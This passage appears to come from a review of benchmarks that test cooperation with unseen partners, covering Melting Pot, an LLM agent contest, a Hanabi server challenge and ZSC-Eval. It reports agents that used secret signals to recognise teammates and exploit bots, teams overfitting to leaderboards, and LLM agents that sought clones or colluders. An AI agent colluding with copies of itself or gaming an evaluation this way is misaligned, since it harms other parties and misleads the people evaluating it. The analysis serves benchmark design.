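In the practice phase, teams could learn about the hidden scenarios from their scores. AIcrowd (2023), the platform that hosted the contest, allowed two submissions a day, so a team could try up to 20 versions on the 12 practice scenarios. Those 12 made up nearly a quarter of the final test. If a team used the feedback to raise its score by 0.2 on them and gained nothing on the other 39, its final score would rise by about 0.05, assuming each game had a similar number of scenarios. Allowing fewer submissions or using separate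 practice scenarios would have reduced this modest advantage further.

The similarity between the hidden and public scenarios probably mattered more. The organisers drew both from the same classes of scenario and varied details such as the number of focal players and the mixture of bots. AIcrowd also told entrants that the practice scenarios came from the same distribution as the final ones. A team that had prepared for free riders and reciprocators could therefore expect to meet similar bots in the final scenarios.

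Trivedi and colleagues had deliberately matched the final scenarios to the public ones so that scores on the public set would be a useful guide. After the contest, they concluded that the two sets may have been more alike than they had anticipated, and recommended more varied scenarios for future contests. A hidden test built this way can detect that a team has memorised how a particular bot moves, but is much less likely to detect that a team has designed its agents around the known types of bot.

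In each phase, eight teams scored above the best baseline, so the hidden scenarios evidently were not too hard for all the leading entries. But this count is little help in judging how well the agents generalized, because they may have coped well with new partners or the new partners may have been familiar types.

### How agents recognised their teammates

The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a separate program for each game. In Territory, each agent began by signalling to its neighbours: it turned around and fired its claiming beam in a fixed sequence. If a neighbour did not perform the same sequence, the agent classified that neighbour as a bot.

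An agent usually sees only four of the other eight players at the start, so the team added a greeting for later meetings. When two players came into view of each other for the first time, each had to fire its claiming beam. The program used the beam only for these signals and had only eight other players to greet, so any player that fired it more than eight times had to be a bot.

The agents then left one another's territory alone, but they took walls that were unclaimed or belonged to bots and attacked bots that came within reach. They stayed out of the bots' line of fire and took advantage of the delay before a bot could fire again. Trivedi and colleagues describe one video in which two focal agents kill the only bot and then share the territory.

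Several other teams had the same idea:

- One had its Territory agents begin by colouring only the middle of each surrounding wall. In Allelopathic Harvest, where players take on the colour they last planted, it planned to mark its agents by turning them blue. It had confused red with blue in its code and found the mistake only on the last day.
- Another lined its agents up by the river in Clean Up and counted them at step 30. Two teammates became one part-time cleaner and one eater, while three became one full-time cleaner and two eaters.
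- A third thought the ideal strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma was to cooperate with teammates and defect against bots. It couldn't find a way to tell them apart, so it trained its agents to cooperate with everyone.

The contest's score rewarded this idea. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. A defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 and leaves the cooperator with nothing. Suppose five focal players and three bots all meet equally often, and every player carries only one kind of token in each encounter. The average rewards per encounter are:

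| What focal players do | Focal players, if bots always cooperate | Those bots | Focal players, if bots always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with everyone | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Defect against everyone | 2.71 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Cooperate only with teammates | 3.86 | 0.86 | 2.14 |

Focal players that recognise their teammates do best with either kind of bot. When the bots cooperate, these focal players average 3.86, compared with 3.00 if they cooperated with everyone, while the bots' average falls from 3.00 to 0.86. The total for all eight players also falls, from 24 to about 21.9. Bots that retaliate would make this strategy less attractive, and three of the six public scenarios for this game had such bots.

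The program that won the contest overall did not manage this in the Prisoner's Dilemma game. It preferred red tokens, which stand for defection, regardless of whom it was about to meet. Trivedi and colleagues analysed eight entries and rated it the weakest in this game.

Agents can recognise their teammates without harming anyone. The agents that lined up by the river used the signal to divide the work, and a real manufacturer's cars might reasonably recognise one another too. But recognition changes what the test measures. In a resident scenario, a population can earn much of its score from prearranged cooperation among its own members, without learning anything about the strangers except that they aren't teammates.

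Agents trained only with their own population have little reason to develop signals that distinguish them from outsiders, because they never meet any. The organisers had assumed that learned agents would not exploit the difference between focal players and bots, and had not allowed for people hand-coding agents to do so.

### High scores and poor company

Trivedi and colleagues examined the top 12 entries and found that teams with high focal returns often left the bots with low returns. The problem was particularly severe among hand-written programs. The contest had ranked teams only by focal return, and Trivedi and colleagues now recommend using several measures of social welfare.

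The final average also hid failures in individual games. The top two teams did very well in some games and very badly in others. Their high scores could offset their low ones because the organisers scored the worst baseline 0 and the best 1, but let entrants score outside that range. An entry that scored 2.5 in one game and 0.5 in each of the other three would average 1.0, the same as an entry that matched the best baseline in every game. Trivedi and colleagues suggest ranking teams by their scores in each game, so that a team can't win by excelling in only a few.

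To check whether a few unusual episodes had determined the ranking, they also recalculated it using the interquartile mean of each entry's episodes. The teams stayed in the same order, although their scores moved closer together. This check protects against lucky episodes, but it can't detect a population that reliably does well by harming the bots.

Hiding the scenarios prevented some kinds of leakage, since nobody could train against the 51 sets of bots, study their code or write a rule for a particular bot's habits. But secrecy could not have stopped the signals, which work because the bots don't know them. To counter a signal, a bot would have to learn it from the entry itself, for example by copying its neighbours. A simpler remedy would have been to lower a team's score for harm to the bots. Agents could still have used signals to share out the cleaning, but they would have gained less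 by using them to choose victims.

### Hidden partners for language models

The next contest, in 2024, used agents built on large language models. Smith and colleagues gave all entrants the same model, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters, so a team with a large budget couldn't win by using a stronger one. They asked entrants to write the code around it that stores memories, processes observations and builds the model's prompts. The contest drew 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents.

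Entrants could test one submission a day on public scenarios. The organisers then ran the agents in 14 held-out scenarios with different settings and co-players. They called this a "veil of ignorance" because entrants had to write an agent without knowing whom it would meet or what position it would occupy. They also gave each copy of an agent its own memories and personality, so entrants could not tailor the code to one character.

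The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from the lowest possible score in each scenario to the highest. Unlike in Melting Pot, an agent's score on this scale doesn't depend on the other entries. Only five agents clearly beat the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent". Scores tended to be lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation or following conventions. Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024, so these results are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

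Several entrants reported much higher scores in development than in the final test. Smith and colleagues take this as a possible sign of overfitting to the public scenarios. Harder final scenarios could also explain the gap, and some of them did include uncooperative co-players. Still, entrants had plenty of opportunity to overfit. In a survey, they described watching the public leaderboard and changing their agents to follow whatever was doing well. Some gave their agents obscure names so that rivals could not guess how the agents worked. AIcrowd had dealt with a similar concern in the Melting Pot contest by removing sample videos from its leaderboard.

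Of the contest entries, Secret AIgent looked for clones of itself to cooperate with, and Sherlock looked for possible colluders and changed its strategy if it found any. They came 20th and 23rd out of 26 agents, including the baseline, which came 16th. One likely reason is that most scenarios gave high rewards only for cooperation, so agents had less to gain from treating outsiders badly. The small model may also have been poor at detecting clones, or the two agents may have had unrelated weaknesses.

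After the held-out scenarios, the organisers had the top five agents and the baseline play with one another. This gave each agent partners that its developer could not have obtained in advance, because rival teams had only just finished writing them. The ranking changed considerably. These are the agents' Elo ratings, which rise and fall with wins and losses in pairwise comparisons:

| Agent | Held-out scenarios | Play among the finalists |
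|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 | 1433 |
| fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 |
| super_agent | 1566 | 1476 |
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 1561 |
| loss_aversion_agent | 1562 | 1533 |
| Baseline | 1477 | 1459 |

The agent that ranked first with the organisers' co-players came last among the finalists, below the baseline, and the agent that had ranked fourth won. Other ways of combining the results put the former leader fourth instead of last, but all gave the same winner. The ratings come from different groups of opponents, so their sizes are not directly comparable, and the first four or five agents were close together to begin with. Even so, the agents' results with one hidden set of partners were evidently not enough to predict how they would do with another.

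### Partners behind a server

Contest organisers usually publish their hidden scenarios when the contest ends. Trivedi and colleagues planned to release all 51 of theirs, and Smith and colleagues have published theirs. Other researchers can then check the results, but developers can also train on the scenarios, so an organiser who wants another hidden test has to build a new one.

The alternative is to keep the partners permanently on a server. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) does this for the card game Hanabi. It uses four bots, two for two-player and two for three-player games, trained to imitate people who play on the website hanab.live. The bots first learned to predict human moves from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games. They then improved through self-play, with a penalty for departing too far from the human style.

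Dizdarević and colleagues have released 3,079 of the games, about 2% of the total, and kept the rest private along with the bots. Researchers who want to test an agent must register the experiment in advance. According to the challenge's blog (AH2AC2), they then receive a private key for a single run of 1,000 games. The server sends the agent only what a player in its seat would see, and automatically publishes the result on a leaderboard.

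This arrangement prevents most of the ways to inflate a score that Melting Pot leaves open. Developers can't train with the bots, and with only a single run they can't test 20 saved copies and report the best. Automatic publication also makes it harder to hide a disappointing result. The protection depends on how strictly the organisers limit registrations, since a team that could register ten variants of an agent could still choose the best one.

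Developers can know what kind of partners the bots are, and the server isn't meant to prevent this. All the human games follow the H-Group conventions, a collection of strategies that players on the site learn and combine, and the released games show them in use. Developers can therefore prepare for these conventions without access to a bot. A language model may even have been trained on text about them. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest of Dizdarević and colleagues' baselines in three-player games, though this alone doesn't show that its training covered the conventions.

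Keeping partners private makes research harder to reproduce, and Dizdarević and colleagues themselves criticise earlier Hanabi studies for this. Those studies also tested agents with bots trained on human games, but the developers released neither the bots nor the data, so other groups could not repeat the tests. A public server helps because everyone can test with the same partners. But outsiders still can't rebuild the bots from the same data, check them for strange habits, or replay a failed game with one move changed. If the server closes, nobody will be able to repeat the published tests.

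It also prevents other researchers from running some of the most useful checks on a benchmark. Training a best response for BR-Prox, or an exploiter to test a score scale, takes far more than 1,000 games. With partners on a server, only the organisers can run such checks, and other researchers have to rely on what the organisers choose to report.

Researchers once expected to share such pools openly. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a test for AI, recommended scoring agents with a held-out pool of teammates and anticipated standard pools for both training and testing. It also recommended giving each agent ten games that its new teammates had played among themselves, so that it could study their conventions before playing with them. This would give every agent the same amount of information about its test partners, whereas with a public pool the amount depends on how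 closely each developer chooses to examine the pool.

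## Whether the partner pools stand for the partners met in use

The private Hanabi bots were trained on human games, which gives some reason to expect them to play like people. Melting Pot and ZSC-Eval make their partners without records of human play. Their pools can be very varied and unfamiliar to an agent, yet include no partner like those it will meet after release.

A pool of test partners could include every kind of partner an agent meets in use, and it could also match how common each kind is. Including every kind is enough for finding the agent's weaknesses, but the agent's average score predicts how well it will do in use only if the proportions match too.

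### From requirements to rewards

Wang and colleagues rely on the reward hypothesis to argue that a policy trained on the right reward approximates a partner met in use. They choose event rewards because designers commonly use them in applications such as care robots and team sports.

This argument works best when the partner is a machine. A company that builds a care robot may well choose rewards for events such as fetching a cup and train the robot to maximize them. Another company's robot would then meet a partner made in much the same way as ZSC-Eval's. But nobody wrote a reward function for the person who lives in the care home. In principle, some reward function will fit almost any fixed behaviour, but the designer still wouldn't know which one to use.

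Even with the right reward, a trained agent may behave quite unlike a person. Simmons and colleagues checked this in their spacecraft game. Twenty people each flew ten landings alone. So did 45 ordinary trained agents and 45 agents with human-like limits on reaction and perception. Simmons and colleagues described each player by 22 features, such as how long they held a button, and compared groups by *energy distance*:

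$$\mathcal{E}(X,Y) = 2\,\mathbb{E}|X-Y| - \mathbb{E}|X-X'| - \mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|$$

$X$ and $X'$ are two players drawn from one group, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are two from the other. Subtracting the spread within each group keeps a group from looking distant just because its players vary. Two random halves of the human group were 1.19 apart. The limited agents were 4.12 from the people, and the ordinary agents were 7.41 from them. Ordinary agents pressed the side thrusters 6.12 times a second, compared with 0.94 for people and 1.62 for the limited agents. With only 20 people, the distances are rough, but it is fairly certain that the limited agents are closer to people than the ordinary agents are.

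ZSC-Eval's cooks have no such limits. In the human study described below, 400 steps took about a minute, so a trained cook could choose a new action nearly seven times a second. The half-trained checkpoints in the pool are clumsier, but because they haven't fully learned the game, they probably make different mistakes from a person who notices a full pot half a second late.

There is some evidence that event rewards produce behaviour that matters to people. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), teams of a person and an agent delivered significantly more dishes when the agent was trained using behaviour rewards than when it was a self-play agent, in every kitchen except Forced Coordination. In that kitchen a single cook fills the pots, plates the soup and delivers it, so changing the rewards for those events does little to vary how partners behave. The events therefore have to suit the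 kitchen, and even well-chosen events don't show that any real person has the preferences in the pool.

### 145 people in two kitchens

Wang and colleagues tested their pool indirectly, by checking whether it ranks training methods as people do. They recruited 152 people through a university platform and kept valid data from 145, aged 18 to 35, of whom 70 had played the commercial Overcooked game. Each participant played 14 rounds of 400 steps, one with each of seven agents in each of two kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Wang and colleagues identified each agent by its hat colour and randomized the order of agents and kitchens.

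Participants were asked to score as highly as they could, and earned a bonus for reaching 160 points with any agent in a kitchen. These incentives make them unusually similar to the reward-maximizing partners ZSC-Eval assumes. Someone cooking at home may also care about tidiness or not being hurried.

The published comparison covers five methods: HSP, MEP, FCP, COLE and self-play. It uses Spearman's rank correlation, which for $n$ methods is

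$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a method's rank with people and its rank with the test partners. Identical rankings score 1 and exactly reversed ones −1.

| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval's partners | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Models that imitate people | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

In Counter Circuit, the five methods ranked in the same order with people as with ZSC-Eval's partners: HSP, FCP, MEP, COLE, self-play. In Coordination Ring, the order with people was MEP, FCP, HSP, COLE, self-play, while with ZSC-Eval's partners FCP and HSP traded places. The human imitators gave the same order as ZSC-Eval's partners in Coordination Ring, so ZSC-Eval's advantage over them comes entirely from Counter Circuit.

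Five methods are too few to prove much. They can be ordered in 120 ways, and five of those orderings correlate at 0.90 or more with any given ranking (the ranking itself and the four that swap two neighbours). A random ordering would therefore reach 0.90 about 4% of the time. Matching ZSC-Eval's results across both kitchens by chance would be much rarer, at 9 in 14,400 if the kitchens were independent, so chance is a poor explanation for the overall agreement.

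But some of the agreement was easy to get. Self-play ranked last in both kitchens with all three kinds of test partner, as it did with people, and COLE ranked fourth with both ZSC-Eval's partners and the imitators, which leaves only three methods to order. Random orderings of these three would match people at least as well as ZSC-Eval did in 5 of 36 cases (14%). One of the three, HSP, may rank higher because its training partners were made like the test partners.

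A matching order also doesn't show whether the differences match in size. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026), which concerns simulated users of language models, says that a stand-in used for screening has to put the conditions in the right order. One that replaces human measurements also has to reproduce the overall level and the size of the differences between conditions. The rank correlations are evidence only about suitability for screening. An agent with a BR-Prox of 0.8 in ZSC-Eval might do much better or worse than that with people.

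### Other people, other rankings

The human ranking may be unreliable. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) tested four of the same methods with 36 students. In Counter Circuit, teams averaged 76 points with COLE, 50 with MEP, 41 with HSP and 23 with FCP. Wang and colleagues' participants had ranked these four in nearly the opposite order (the correlation between the two human rankings is −0.8), so a pool that agreed perfectly with their ranking would have disagreed badly with the students' results.

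The samples differed in size and experience (23 of the 36 students were unfamiliar with the game). The agents may also have come from different training runs. Whatever the reason, a benchmark's correlation with a human ranking can't be more reliable than the ranking itself.

Tests with artificial partners can still identify a clear winner. Zhang and colleagues recruited 73 people through Prolific, a site for paid online studies, to play 200-step games with six agents in the same two kitchens. Their method, CECP, trains an agent with many partners in many computer-generated kitchens, leaving out the standard ones. It scored highest with people, with human imitators and in cross-play, and the participants rated it the most adaptable. When several artificial tests and people agree on first place, that is fairly convincing evidence for the winner, but little evidence for the order of close rivals.

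Simmons and colleagues note that researchers rarely test whether cross-play rankings predict results with people. Simmons's team plans to test this with 100 participants and the team's four types of agent.

### A high score without much cooperation

Biswas and colleagues also asked whether reward is a good measure of teamwork. They counted *constructive interdependencies*, which are hand-overs where one player's action makes the other's possible, such as putting down an onion that the other picks up. A hand-over counts only if the object ends up contributing to the goal and the players don't just pass it back and forth.

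In human-agent teams, the number of these hand-overs rose with reward in Forced Coordination ($r = 0.81$) but barely in Counter Circuit ($r = 0.19$). The first result follows largely from the layout, where each soup needs four hand-overs because three onions and a dish have to cross the barrier. Teams with COLE averaged 56.87 points there, or 2.84 soups at 20 points each. That would require 11.4 hand-overs, which is how many they made.

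In Counter Circuit, each cook can make soup alone. Teams with COLE delivered nearly four soups there and averaged 1.9 useful hand-overs. By Biswas and colleagues' count, the agents failed to take up between 70% and 98% of the hand-overs that people started. Some of these may not have been offers, since a person can put an onion down just to free their hands.

Two cooks who rarely hand things to each other may still be working sensibly if each makes soup and keeps out of the other's way. But a team can also score well because the person works around an unhelpful agent, and the reward looks the same in both cases. BR-Prox can't separate them either, because it is only a ratio of two rewards.

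Wang and colleagues asked their participants to rank the agents' ability to cooperate, and these rankings generally agreed with the scores. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the game displayed the score during play and the instructions asked people to rank agents "according to their performance". Some participants may have ranked the agents by the scores they remembered.

### What the behaviour plots show

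Two sets of partners can produce the same ranking of methods even if they behave quite differently. Wang and colleagues' charts of event counts give more direct evidence about behaviour. In these charts, the partners chosen by BR-Div are spread more widely than the self-play populations or the human imitators.

The spread shows that the partners vary in how often they do things, but not that they cover human play, because the charts include no people. Wang and colleagues themselves argue that the imitators don't fully mimic human behaviour. Even within a wide spread, the partners may miss some ways of playing. For example, a person who fetches onions for half the game and then serves soup might land in the middle of the chart, between cooks who always fetch and cooks who always serve, without playing like either.

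Wang and colleagues recorded the players' movements in every round, about 2,030 human games in all. They could count the events in those games and add the human players to the charts. For a fair comparison, the test partners would have to play with the same seven agents as the humans did, since what a cook does depends on who else is in the kitchen.

A pool that matches the partners met in use on some features could still misrepresent them overall. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) tried to make simulated airline and shop customers more lifelike by changing their instructions. The simulated customers became more like real ones on some features, but their overall similarity index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

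### Failures that any stranger could cause

Work by Gessler and colleagues suggests another reason why agreement with human rankings need not mean human-like partners. They attribute most failures with new partners in Overcooked to unfamiliar positions. If they are right, an agent may fail with a person and with a strange bot for the same reason, even if the two are otherwise unalike.

They illustrate this with a button game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, each of which can light either of two bulbs. An odd-numbered bulb always means one animal and an even-numbered bulb the other, so Bob can always work out the answer. Agents from ten pairs trained in self-play still failed with partners from other pairs, because each Bob had learned only the bulbs his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner.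 The random Alice would also make an excellent test partner, even though nobody would play like her, because she would expose any Bob who had learned only a few bulbs.

On this view, an Overcooked pool has to create the situations that people create, and its partners' preferences matter less. Gessler and colleagues found that when they put plates on several counters in Cramped Room, published agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. A test partner that left plates around would expose this weakness, whatever rewards it was trained on.

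In some games, positions are only part of the problem. Gessler and colleagues built new kitchens, called OvercookedV2, in which cooks see only nearby squares and may have to tell each other which recipe to make. In one kitchen, agents trained in self-play averaged 154 points with their own partners and −55 with others. Training from varied starting positions raised the average with others only to −17. Test partners for such a kitchen would need to communicate the way partners met in use do. Gessler and colleagues tested only trained agents, so it remains open how far positions or communication explain failures with people.

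### Melting Pot's strangers

Leibo and colleagues want agents to cope with unfamiliar individuals "who may well be human". Agapiou and colleagues compare Melting Pot to agent-based models in economics, which simulate a society to study its behaviour. They hope the benchmark will make researchers consider the social effects of their agents early, but they still want to measure those effects in the real world.

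The bots are fixed policies that designers chose for a purpose, such as planting green berries. Both Melting Pot papers report experiments with trained agents only, and there seems to be no published test of whether populations that score well also do well with people. The proposal to treat harm to the bots as a sign of harm to people has the same gap. A person who keeps losing berries to an agent might complain, retaliate or leave, but a bot does only what its training or program allows.

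Studies of people in two of the games offer some indirect evidence. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) examined human groups in Clean Up and found the same social dilemma that earlier research had found for learning agents. People and agents may respond to it differently, however. The study is about people's concern for their reputation, and none of the bots in the nine Clean Up scenarios was designed to care about its own.

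*Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) had people play Coins with trained agents to study how warm and competent the agents seemed. Each participant met four agents over a series of 300-step games. The study did not test Melting Pot scores, but a similar one could by replacing the bots with people.

### Partners as probes

Test partners can be useful even if they don't resemble the partners agents meet in use. Free riders who never clean the river, whatever happens, may be rarer among people than those who clean now and then. But if a population starves among such free riders, its developer learns that the agents don't clean when nobody else will. Similarly, no road will carry only copies of one driver, but Leibo and colleagues' test with copies of a single agent reveals agents that rely on others to do part of the job.

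Unlike a representative sample, such a probe should be one that a good agent can pass, and a failure should point to a particular weakness. The free riders in Clean Up meet the second standard better than the first, since even an exploiter trained directly against them did no better than a random agent.

The results of probes shouldn't be averaged as if they came from a sample. Five of the nine Clean Up scenarios contain bots that clean only if others do, at least after the opening steps. Suppose a population scores 0.9 in each of those and 0.3 in the other four. Its average is 0.63. If only one group in ten that it met in use was of the first kind, its expected score would be

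$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.36$$

The number of scenarios of each kind reflects what the designers wanted to examine, and they did not present it as an estimate of how often people reciprocate.

ZSC-Eval's pool is also better suited to probing than to prediction, although Wang and colleagues present it as an approximation of the partners met in use. They select partners because the best responses to them differ, deliberately discarding information about how common each kind is. Their formal objective averages over possible partners, giving each equal weight. A developer who knew the real proportions could reweight the scores, as in the Clean Up example, but only for the kinds of partner in the pool.

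Failures with test partners are more informative than successes. An agent that can't work with a cook who avoids onions has a weakness, whether or not its future users avoid onions. But an agent that works well with all 20 partners in a kitchen may still fail with a person who changes habits halfway through the game. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports results with artificial partners, human imitators and people separately, so readers can see a bad score with one group even when the scores with the others are good.
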